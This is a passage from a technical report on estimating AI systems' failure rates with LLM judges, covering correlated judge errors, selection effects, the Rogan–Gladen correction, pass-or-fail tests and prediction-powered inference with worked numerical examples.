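Ten judges count as ten independent judges when the correlation between them, ρ, is zero. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. As the tester adds judges, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is less than five here.

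Errors were more strongly correlated among better judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a general set of paired answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of items independently, they are both wrong on 0.64%. Hossain and colleagues found joint errors at 7.7 times the rate expected by chance, which would be about 5% in this example. On a set of safety comparisons, the three models were right on 71% of items on average, but their majority vote was right on only 68%. A majority vote can be less accurate than its average member when two judges often err on the same item, because their two wrong votes outweigh the third judge's right one.

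*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the 100 people often disagreed with each other.

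Shared errors also make confidence intervals too narrow if the tester counts every vote as a separate observation. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 outputs, the tester has 1,000 votes but only 100 outputs. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons of this kind. In up to 28% of them, a difference was statistically significant when the votes were treated as independent but not when the data were analysed by item.

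Panels can still help if their members make different errors. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety comparisons from 67.3% to 71.3%. On the general set, the same mixed panel did slightly worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose a voting method before relying on the panel.

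### How selection concentrates a judge's errors

A judge's error rates normally describe outputs drawn at random, but testers often search for outputs that the judge flags, or choose systems that it doesn't flag. Both kinds of selection can make the judge's mistakes far more common in the results than in the random sample.

Many attack tests try each request repeatedly and count a success if the judge flags any response. If the model never actually fails, the judge has an FPR of f and the N tries are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

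1 − (1 − f)^N

If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly marks at least one of 100 failed tries as a success is 63%. To keep this chance below 5%, the judge would need an FPR of about 0.05%. One attack in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues used up to 10,000 tries per request. With that many tries, the same limit would require an FPR of about 0.0005%.

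The probability of a false success is lower when false alarms cluster. If the judge wrongly flags every response to 1% of requests and no response to the others, its average FPR is still 1%, but 100 tries produce a false success on only 1% of requests. Real judges are probably in between, so testers can't work out the inflation from the average FPR alone.

A test that stops at the first flag can still count a false alarm as a success. Suppose a model fails on one try in 1,000, and the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. Only 7.4% of the judge's flags are correct, so a success based on one flag is very likely a false alarm. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. If each has a 21.6% chance of being harmful, as in their sample, and the chances are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one of five is harmful and a 91% chance that at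 least one of ten is. They also multiplied reported success rates by the share of flags that people had confirmed. In one comparison, the attack based on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

The choice of test questions can also introduce selection effects. Schwinn and colleagues propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, where average accuracy rises to 70%. Since they chose the requests and measured accuracy with the same labels, some of that improvement is probably luck. The failure rate on requests that are easy to judge may also differ from the rate on the rest.

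Choosing the system with the fewest flags creates the opposite error, because even with a perfect judge, that system may just have been lucky. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 0.1% of the time, using 3,000 outputs per version, there is a 64% chance that at least one version shows no failures and appears to meet a 0.1% limit. Testing the chosen version again on new outputs removes this bias.

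A new test does not correct for the failures the judge misses. Suppose version A fails 1% of the time and the judge catches 80% of its failures, while version B fails 2% of the time and the judge catches 30%. With no false alarms, the flagged rates are 0.8% for A and 0.6% for B, so the developer chooses B, which fails twice as often. A larger test makes this mistake more likely.

The same thing can happen when developers use a judge's flags to improve a single system. If they start with version A and eliminate every kind of failure that the judge catches, the system still fails 0.2% of the time, and the judge's TPR on the remaining failures is zero. After 3,000 outputs without a flag, dividing by the old TPR of 80% gives an upper bound of 0.125%, which is below the true rate. The developers can discover that the TPR has fallen only if someone checks outputs that the judge passed.

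## Correcting the rate with the judge's measured error rates

Since the flagged rate equals FPR + J × θ, a tester who knows a judge's TPR and FPR can subtract the FPR and divide by J to recover the failure rate:

θ = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. In the running example, where the judge flags 2.78% of outputs, the estimator gives 0.78% / 0.78 = 1%, the true failure rate.

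The correction is exact if the tester knows both error rates exactly. In practice, the tester estimates them from a calibration set, and the sampling error in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate.

### Small errors in the FPR

Suppose the flagged rate is exactly 2.78%, but the tester's estimates of the judge's error rates are slightly off.

| Estimated TPR | Estimated FPR | Corrected failure rate |
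|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 2% (correct) | 1.00% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 80% | 3% | −0.29% |
| 70% | 2% | 1.15% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.89% |

An error of half a point in the FPR changes the corrected rate far more than an error of ten points in the TPR. False alarms make up 1.98 of the 2.78 points, so the formula subtracts one number from another that is only slightly larger. In general, a one-point error in the FPR changes the corrected rate by about (1 − θ)/J points, and a one-point error in the TPR changes it by about θ/J. At a failure rate of 1%, the effect of an FPR error is therefore 99 times that of a TPR error of the same size.

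Errors of half a percentage point in the estimated FPR are common. A calibration set with 950 non-failures will contain 19 false alarms on average, and 24 would put the estimated FPR at 2.5%. About one such calibration set in twenty will contain 27 or more, which makes the corrected rate negative. Lee and colleagues' code replaces negative values with zero, so a system that fails 1% of the time would then get an estimated failure rate of zero.

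Dividing by J magnifies whatever error is in the numerator. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in this report's terms is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / J²

Here p is the flagged rate among n judge-labelled outputs, and the calibration set contains n₀ non-failures and n₁ failures. With n = 10,000, n₀ = 950 and n₁ = 50, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.62 points. If the judge's TPR were 41% instead of 80%, this would halve J and double the standard error to 1.23 points.

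### When the correction makes things worse

Correcting the raw flagged rate removes most of its bias but makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the raw rate.

In the running example, the correction can make the estimate less accurate if the calibration set is small. The raw rate has a root-mean-square error of about 1.79 percentage points, nearly all of it bias. With 1,000 calibration labels, the corrected rate's error is only 0.62 points. With 100 labels, five of them failures, it is about 1.85 points if the tester leaves negative estimates as they are. The raw rate at least errs on the safe side here by overstating the failure rate, whereas the corrected rate is too low about half the time and should never serve as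 an upper bound.

Lee and colleagues found a similar effect when they ranked six chatbots using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeated the test on 100 random splits. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores reproduced the human ranking in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected scores reproduced it in 75% of splits and the raw scores in 61%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the ranking, and the correction raised this to 37% even with the smaller calibration set. A correction is most likely to make a ranking worse when the raw scores have little bias to remove.

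### Including the judge's uncertainty in the interval

An interval around the corrected rate has to allow for sampling error in the flagged rate, the TPR and the FPR. Lee and colleagues use a method that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 for estimating disease prevalence. It adjusts the counts before applying the variance formula above. For both the TPR and the FPR, the tester adds one imaginary flagged output and one imaginary unflagged output, so 40 caught failures out of 50 become 41 out of 52. For a 95% interval, the tester also adds about four imaginary outputs to the judge-labelled set, half of them flagged. The method then shifts the centre of the interval slightly.

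The adjustment matters most when a judge makes no mistakes on a small calibration set. Without it, the estimated TPR would be 100% and its estimated variance zero, so the calculation would treat it as certain that the judge never misses a failure.

Suppose the judge flags 278 of 10,000 outputs, and in the calibration set it catches 40 of 50 failures and wrongly flags 19 of 950 non-failures. The 95% interval for the failure rate then runs from zero to about 2.2%, which includes the true rate of 1%.

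With 200 calibration labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested, in the same simulations where the ordinary interval almost never did. On the Chatbot Arena data, it contained the true value in 95% to 99% of splits, depending on the chatbot, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Intervals that wide may be acceptable for a chatbot's win rate but would be useless for a failure rate near 1%.

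### Dividing the calibration labels

The variance formula also shows which labels are worth collecting. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so most of the calibration set should be non-failures. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for judges with low error rates:

n₁ / n₀ ≈ [p / (1 − p)] × √((1 − TPR) / FPR)

Since the tester doesn't know the error rates in advance, the procedure starts with a small pilot, such as ten outputs of each kind. The tester estimates the two error rates from the pilot, combines them with the flagged rate to get the ratio, and collects the remaining labels in that ratio.

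In the running example, the rule splits 1,000 labels into 83 failures and 917 non-failures. This gives a standard error of 0.63 points, compared with 0.82 for an equal split. The rule approximates the failure rate with the flagged rate, which is inaccurate when most flags are false alarms. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 28 failures and 972 non-failures, but this only lowers the standard error to 0.62 points.

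Finding the failures is harder than deciding how many are needed. If 1% of outputs are failures, a person has to read about 8,300 random outputs to find 83 failures. The person could then estimate the failure rate from those outputs without the judge, with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. Taking failures only from the outputs that the judge flagged would require less reading, but the estimated TPR would always be 100% because the judge would have flagged every failure in the sample.

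### When human labels alone do better

Even without a target number of failures, a tester who can get 1,000 careful labels still has to choose between using them to calibrate the judge and labelling 1,000 random outputs to count the failures directly. If 1% of outputs are failures, the failure rate from direct counting has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, half that of the corrected rate. Ten failures in 1,000 outputs give an exact 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%, which is narrower than the judge-based interval.

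Lee and colleagues work out when calibration is the better choice, assuming an unlimited supply of judge labels. The corrected rate has the lower variance if

θ(1 − θ) > [θ × TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − θ) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

The condition is easiest to read for a judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures.

| Judge's accuracy on each class | Lowest failure rate at which calibration wins |
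|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.04% |
| 99.9% | 0.10% |

For rare failures, such a judge's error rate therefore has to be about as low as the failure rate. But the two error rates don't have to be equally low. With a TPR of 80% and a failure rate of 1%, calibration does better if the FPR is below about 0.47%.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough for any win rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between chatbots. Whether a judge is accurate enough therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and newer models may be accurate enough more often.

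The Rogan–Gladen formula performs poorly here partly because it uses the calibration set only to measure the judge's error rates. A random calibration set also shows directly how often the system fails, and prediction-powered inference and the likelihood method below use both kinds of information. But because the Rogan–Gladen formula ignores the calibration set's failure rate, the set can contain extra failures or come from another system on which the judge has the same error rates.

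### A pass-or-fail test

Developers often need to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit, and an exact estimate is less important. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this purpose, which works as follows:

1. Set a limit α on the failure rate. The null hypothesis is that the system fails at least that often, and the system passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. The tester accepts a 5% risk of passing a system that should fail.
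2. Estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from the calibration set.
3. Translate the limit into the flagged rate of a system that exactly meets it, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
4. Subtract a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors from α′.
5. Run the judge on a large separate sample, and pass the system if the flagged rate is below the result.

The standard error in step 4 is the square root of

α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀

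These are the same three terms as in the variance of the corrected rate, but calculated for a system exactly at the limit. The test compares flagged rates directly, so the formula doesn't divide by J².

Suppose the limit is 5%, the judge labels 10,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 50 failures and 950 non-failures. The judge's estimated TPR is 80% and its estimated FPR is 2%, so α′ is 2% + (80% − 2%) × 5% = 5.9%.

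| Source of uncertainty | Variance (millionths) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, from 10,000 judge labels | 5.6 | 17% |
| TPR, from 50 failures | 8.0 | 25% |
| FPR, from 950 non-failures | 18.6 | 58% |
| Total | 32.2 | 100% |

The standard error is 0.567 points and the margin is 0.93 points, so the system passes only if the judge flags less than about 4.97% of the outputs. That flagged rate corresponds to a failure rate of 3.8%, and a system that fails at that rate passes only about half the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must fail on no more than about 2.6% of outputs.

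More judge labels would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise the threshold only to 5.05%. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 5.51%, and a system that fails 4% of the time would have a 95% chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". They prove that it persists no matter how many outputs the judge labels, so the tester can narrow it only by learning more about the judge's error rates.

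They also derive a condition for when their test is more likely to pass a good system than a test that uses the human labels alone. In the worked case, with a calibration set drawn at random from the system's outputs, this happens only if the system's failure rate is between about 4.7% and the 5% limit. Below that range, using the judge makes a good system less likely to pass. For example, a system that fails 3% of the time would pass the judge-based test about 87% of the time, compared with about 94% for a test that uses 1,000 random human labels and no judge.

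### How firm the 5% guarantee is

Feng and colleagues describe the 5% limit on the risk of wrongly passing a system as a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that it holds for the number of labels the tester has. Their theorem is weaker, because it limits the risk to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each sample size. For 50 failures, that factor is 0.14, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The limit therefore approaches 5% only as the samples grow. The remainder comes from treating the estimates as normally distributed, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate for very small calibration sets or rare failures.

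The number of failures in the calibration set can matter more than its total size. For example, suppose a judge with a TPR of 80% and no false alarms labels 10,000 outputs, the calibration set has 1,000 outputs, and the limit on the failure rate is 5%. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 5% should pass the test at most 5% of the time.

| Failures among the 1,000 calibration outputs | Chance that the system wrongly passes |
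|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 50 | 6% |

With only five failures, the judge has a 33% chance of catching them all. If it does, the estimated TPR is 100% with an estimated variance of zero, and the threshold is 4.6%. The judge will flag about 4% of the system's outputs, so the system almost certainly passes. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, as Lang and Reiczigel do, would prevent this by lowering the threshold to about 3.2%.

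Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement. One way to use them is to compute an upper bound on the flagged rate and lower bounds on the TPR and FPR, each with a 1.67% risk of being wrong. The chance that any of the three is wrong is then at most 5%, whatever the sample sizes. In the worked case, the lower bounds are about 65% for the TPR and 1.15% for the FPR. The system passes only if the judge flags less than about 3.9% of outputs, so requiring a guarantee that holds for finite samples lowers the threshold by another percentage point.

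### How the test performed

Feng and colleagues first simulated the test with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. Bad systems passed no more than about 5% of the time, even with very inaccurate judges. When the judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, good systems passed much more often than with human labels alone. When the FPR rose to 50%, this advantage disappeared.

The next experiments used real labels for toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, with judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The results were similar, and the test beat human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. Prediction-powered methods usually passed more good systems than this test, but no practical method performed as well as using a judge with known error rates. These experiments support the 5% guarantee for failure rates of tens of percent, but they provide little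 evidence about a limit of 0.1%, where 100 human labels would usually contain no failures.

One of the paper's examples shows how a bad calibration set can make the test give the wrong result. A small classifier made mistakes on 41% of posts, above the limit of 30%. The calibration set had only 25 posts. The judge caught all eight mistakes in it but wrongly flagged nine of the 17 correct answers, so the estimated FPR was 52.9% and α′, the limit on the judge's flag rate, was 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of the large sample, so the classifier passed.

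Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to these numbers would have exposed the problem, because it gives a corrected failure rate of −17%. A rate this far below zero suggests that the calibration set doesn't represent the outputs in the main test or is too small to use. A tester who only checks whether the flagged rate is below the threshold would miss this, because the flagged rate is well below it.

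Feng and colleagues also warn testers to choose the judge and its prompt on data separate from the calibration set used to measure the judge's error rates. Otherwise the chosen judge's TPR is probably an overestimate, which makes the threshold too lenient.

### Restricting the error rates

If uncertainty about the judge is the main problem, limiting its error rates to plausible values might reduce that uncertainty. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this with constrained maximum likelihood in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*.

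Maximum likelihood estimates θ, TPR and FPR by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. Each calibration output is one of four kinds, such as a failure that the judge caught, with probability θ × TPR, or a false alarm, with probability (1 − θ) × FPR. Each remaining output has only a judge label, which is a flag with probability FPR + J × θ. The product of the probabilities of all the labels is the quantity to maximise.

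Even without constraints, this method improves on the Rogan–Gladen formula because it also uses the share of failures in the calibration set. In the running example, with 1,000 random calibration outputs and 10,000 judge labels, Shen and colleagues' formulas give a variance about 20% lower than with human labels alone. If the judge's error rates were known, the variance would be 69% lower. Constraints can therefore help a lot if they add accurate information about the judge.

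Shen and colleagues derive their constraints from the calibration set. They start by assuming every possible error rate is equally likely, update that assumption with the calibration labels, and keep the central range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. For the worked calibration set, the TPR would have to be between about 72% and 85%, and the FPR between about 1.6% and 2.6%. Without these constraints, if the share of failures in the calibration set conflicts with the flagged rate in the large sample, the fit can reconcile them by moving the error rates far from their observed values.

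In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that treated all outputs alike. For an estimate whose error comes mostly from sampling, this has the same effect as collecting roughly 10% more human labels. A second version divides outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on toxic comments and more than 30% on unsafe responses, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest. But if failures are rare, some groups may contain hardly any.

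Assumptions about the judge's error rates can bias the estimate, and extra data may not remove that bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the tester fixes both error rates at single values. If those values are wrong, the estimate stays wrong however many labels the tester collects, and an error in the FPR again matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the tester fixes the FPR at 2.5% when it is really 2%. With typical data from the running example, the estimated failure rate is about 0.64% instead of 1%. The 1,000 human labels keep the estimate above the 0.36% that the Rogan–Gladen formula gives, but it falls towards 0.36% as the number of judge labels grows.

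Constraints from the calibration set are less rigid, because they narrow around the observed error rates as the tester adds human labels. But this approach uses the same labels both to set the limits and to fit the model, and Shen and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover this. Their experiments measure how close the estimates are to the truth, not how often an upper confidence bound would hold. Feng and colleagues tried similar limits in their pass-or-fail test, based on outside knowledge of the judge. More good systems passed, but the 5% guarantee can fail if the true TPR or FPR is outside the assumed range. For example, if a tester assumes that a judge catches at least 80% of failures when it catches only 60%, the threshold will be too high, and systems with failure rates above the allowed maximum can pass.

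## Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs only an estimate of the judge's bias, which is the combined effect of its TPR and FPR, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula needs a separate estimate of each rate. The tester measures the bias on outputs that have both kinds of label and subtracts it from the flagged rate in a much larger sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, for example of protein structures.

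Let n be the number of outputs with both a judge label and a reference label, and N the number with only a judge label. Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate = (mean judge label on the N outputs) − (mean of judge label minus reference label on the n outputs)

Suppose the running example's judge flags 2.78% of a very large sample. Among 1,000 outputs that people have also labelled, the judge flags 28 and the people find 10 failures. The judge's mean error on these outputs is 1.8 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 2.78% − 1.8% = 0.98%.

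The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes two lines:

expected value of the first term = flagged rate

expected value of the second term = flagged rate − θ

Subtracting the second from the first leaves θ, the failure rate. The proof doesn't use the judge's error rates, so it holds for any judge, even one that flags outputs at random.

The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add:

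variance = Var(judge label)/N + Var(judge label − reference label)/n

A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With many judge labels, the first term is close to zero, and the interval's width depends on how much the judge's error varies across outputs.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator", when some information is easy to collect for everyone but the answers they need are hard to get and come from only a few people. Dorner and colleagues note that Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already used an essentially equivalent method in a 2018 paper to correct automatic scores for generated text. With the scores available then, it made human labels only about 10% more efficient.

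### What the method assumes

PPI requires the n labelled outputs to be a random sample from the same population as the N others, which is stricter than what the Rogan–Gladen formula requires. Take the earlier calibration set of 50 failures and 950 non-failures, to which the tester had added failures. The judge misses 10 of the failures and raises 19 false alarms, so its mean error is 0.9 percentage points. PPI would estimate the failure rate at 2.78% − 0.9% = 1.88%, nearly twice the true value. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1% from the same labels because it does not depend on the set's failure rate.

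As in the pass-or-fail test, the tester must choose the judge and its prompt on separate data. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that adjusting the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements counts as cheating.

Finally, the reference labels have to be right. PPI removes the difference between the judge and the human labellers, so any mistakes the labellers make stay in the estimate.

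PPI works well on real data when these conditions hold. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested it on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored in full, so the true differences between translation systems were known. They used only 20 to 200 of the human scores, along with 800 automatic ones. Intervals from one automatic scorer alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The PPI intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

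Even a judge that agrees well with people needs the correction. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems. In one setting, with a judge whose Cohen's kappa was 0.81, the test found a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### When plain PPI is worse than no judge

In the running example with 1,000 human labels, counting failures in the human labels alone gives a standard error of 0.31 points. Plain PPI gives 0.46 points, even with unlimited judge labels. About 460 human labels without a judge would give the same standard error as plain PPI.

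This happens because the judge makes more mistakes than the system does. Failures make up 1% of outputs, while the judge's false alarms and missed failures together make up 2.18%. Counting failures directly estimates how often the system fails, whereas plain PPI uses the human labels to estimate the judge's bias, which depends on how often the judge makes each type of error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that, in general, plain PPI is less efficient than human labels alone if the variance of the judge's labels is more than twice their covariance with the reference labels. With a TPR of 80% and a failure rate of 1%, plain PPI helps only if the judge's FPR is below about 0.8%.

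The comparison is even less favourable for an upper bound that has to hold at any sample size. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe a version of PPI that avoids the normal approximation by combining separate confidence limits on the flagged rate and the judge's bias. Given 20 false alarms and two missed failures in 1,000 outputs, Clopper–Pearson limits, for example, put false alarms at no less than 1.2% of all outputs and missed failures at no more than 0.7%, each with a 2.5% risk of error. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 2.78% − 1.2% + 0.7%, or about 2.3%. The ten failures that people found in the same 1,000 outputs give an exact upper bound of 1.7% without any judge.

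### PPI++ and the weight λ

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = (mean reference label on the n outputs) + λ × (mean judge label on the N outputs − mean judge label on the n outputs)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and if λ is 1, it is the plain PPI estimate. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. This difference shows whether the labelled sample contains more or fewer flagged outputs than usual. If it contains more, it probably also contains too many failures, and the formula lowers the estimate. Survey statisticians know this version too, as the generalised regression estimator.

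The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(judge label, reference label) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge label)]

For yes-or-no labels and a large N, the best λ is the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among passed ones, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In the running example, 28.8% of flagged outputs and 0.2% of passed outputs are failures, so λ is about 0.29. Each surplus flag in the labelled sample therefore counts as 0.29 of a surplus failure, whereas plain PPI counts it as a whole one.

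Suppose the 1,000 labelled outputs happen to contain 25 false alarms instead of 20, so the judge flags 33 outputs. The plain PPI estimate drops from 0.98% to 0.48%. With λ at 0.29, the estimate is 1% + 0.29 × (2.78% − 3.3%), or about 0.85%.

With the best λ, the standard error in the running example is 0.28 points. Without a judge, people would have to label about 290 more outputs to get the same precision. The first 10,000 judge labels replace about 250 of those 290 human labels, so there is little reason to collect millions. If the estimate is exactly 1%, using the judge lowers the approximate 95% upper bound only modestly, from 1.52% to 1.46%.

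The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between judge labels and reference labels. When N is large, the n human labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels without a judge. Put the other way round, a tester who wants a given precision can do without a share ρ² of the human labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.22. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for at least 0.4, where human labels were worth about 1.6 times as much on average, and not bothering with a judge below 0.2. The judge in the running example, with its 97.8% agreement, barely clears the lower limit.

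The same judge would be much more useful on a system that fails more often.

| True failure rate | ρ² | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 1,030 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 1,290 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 2,090 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 3,040 |

For rare failures, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every failure. At a failure rate of 1%, raising the TPR from 80% to 100% would make the 1,000 labels as informative as about 1,490 labels, while cutting the FPR from 2% to 0.5% would make them as informative as about 1,960.

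### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that if the labelled outputs are a simple random sample, no unbiased method that uses only the yes-or-no labels, and not the content of the outputs, has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ.

Their Theorem 6 limits ρ² when the judge is no better at its task than the system is at its own. If the judge agrees with the reference labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it labels.

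Dorner and colleagues had new, highly capable models in mind, which may be better than any available judge. A short derivation shows that rare failures usually lead to the same limit, even with a capable judge. The system's score is one minus its failure rate, and the judge's agreement is one minus its share of mistakes. The condition therefore says that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures:

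false alarms + missed failures ≥ caught failures + missed failures

The missed failures cancel, leaving the condition that false alarms are at least as common as caught failures, which means that at least half of the judge's flags are wrong. In the running example, 71% of the flags are wrong. If the system fails 0.1% of the time and the judge catches 80% of failures, the limit applies unless the FPR is below 0.08%.

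The limit is also easy to derive for yes-or-no labels. When N is large, ρ² equals λ times Youden's J (0.286 × 0.78 = 0.22 in the running example). For any judge that does better than chance, λ is at most the share of flags that are correct, and J is at most 1, so ρ² can't exceed that share. When only 28.8% of flags are correct, human labels can be worth at most 1.4 times as much, even if the judge catches nearly every failure.

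The limit rises as the judge improves relative to the system. Dorner and colleagues' more general result allows a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, however, even a factor of two was rare. With yes-or-no judge labels, they exceeded it only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Both judges and the systems they grade have improved since then, but the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

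### Too few labels to choose λ

The tester has to estimate λ from the labelled outputs, which are scarce. With few labels, the error in this estimate can outweigh the benefit of the judge's labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write in their abstract that PPI++ intervals "always improve" on intervals from human labels alone, but the ICML paper *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is true only for large samples.

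For normally distributed scores, the usual version of PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge and the reference is above 1/√(n − 2). This condition is easy to meet. The correlation in the running example is 0.47, which is enough with seven or more human labels.

Rare failures need far more labels, because only the failures in the sample reveal much about λ. Mani and colleagues give an exact variance formula that covers this case. It applies to a version called cross-fitting, in which the tester estimates λ on one half of the labelled outputs and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In the running example, the formula gives these standard errors:

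| Human labels | Without a judge | PPI++ with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 points | 1.21 points |
| 1,000 | 0.31 points | 0.29 points |

The two methods perform equally well at about 310 labels, which contain three failures on average. Even with 1,000 labels, having to estimate λ reduces the gain from the equivalent of 290 extra human labels to about 180.

The usual version of PPI++ uses all n labels both to choose λ and to compute the estimate. It tended to have a smaller average error than cross-fitting in Mani and colleagues' experiments, but it has two faults that matter for a safety bound. The first is bias. In the running example with 100 labels, the estimate is on average 0.27 percentage points too low by their formula, so a true rate of 1% would be estimated at 0.73% on average. With 1,000 labels, the bias falls to 0.03 points.

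The interval can also be too narrow. The usual calculation treats λ as known in advance, and it always gives a smaller variance than human labels alone would, even when the true error is larger. On a protein dataset where the correlation was 0.81, intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time; cross-fitting did better. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with the usual PPI significance test in small samples. They suggest a permutation test, which avoids the normal approximation but requires the scores to be distributed symmetrically.

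Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system tested. That may be enough to compare average quality scores, but if a system fails 1% of the time, a sample of 30 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no failures. When it contains none, the estimated λ is zero, and PPI++ gives an estimated failure rate of zero with an interval of zero width.

### PPI compared with the Rogan–Gladen formula

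Chen and colleagues compare the main corrections for yes-or-no labels, assuming a random calibration set and large samples. Under these conditions, plain PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula unless the judge is perfect, and the variance of PPI++ is never higher than that of plain PPI. The unconstrained likelihood method has the same variance as PPI++, so both reduce the variance by about 20% in the running example with 10,000 judge labels.

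With 1,000 random human labels and a very large number of judge labels, the large-sample formulas give the following results for the running example.

| Method | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.59 points | 290 |
| Plain PPI | 0.46 points | 460 |
| Human labels alone | 0.31 points | 1,000 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.28 points | 1,290 |

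The Rogan–Gladen formula does worst because it divides by J, and the gap widens as the judge gets worse. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on each class, the formula's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

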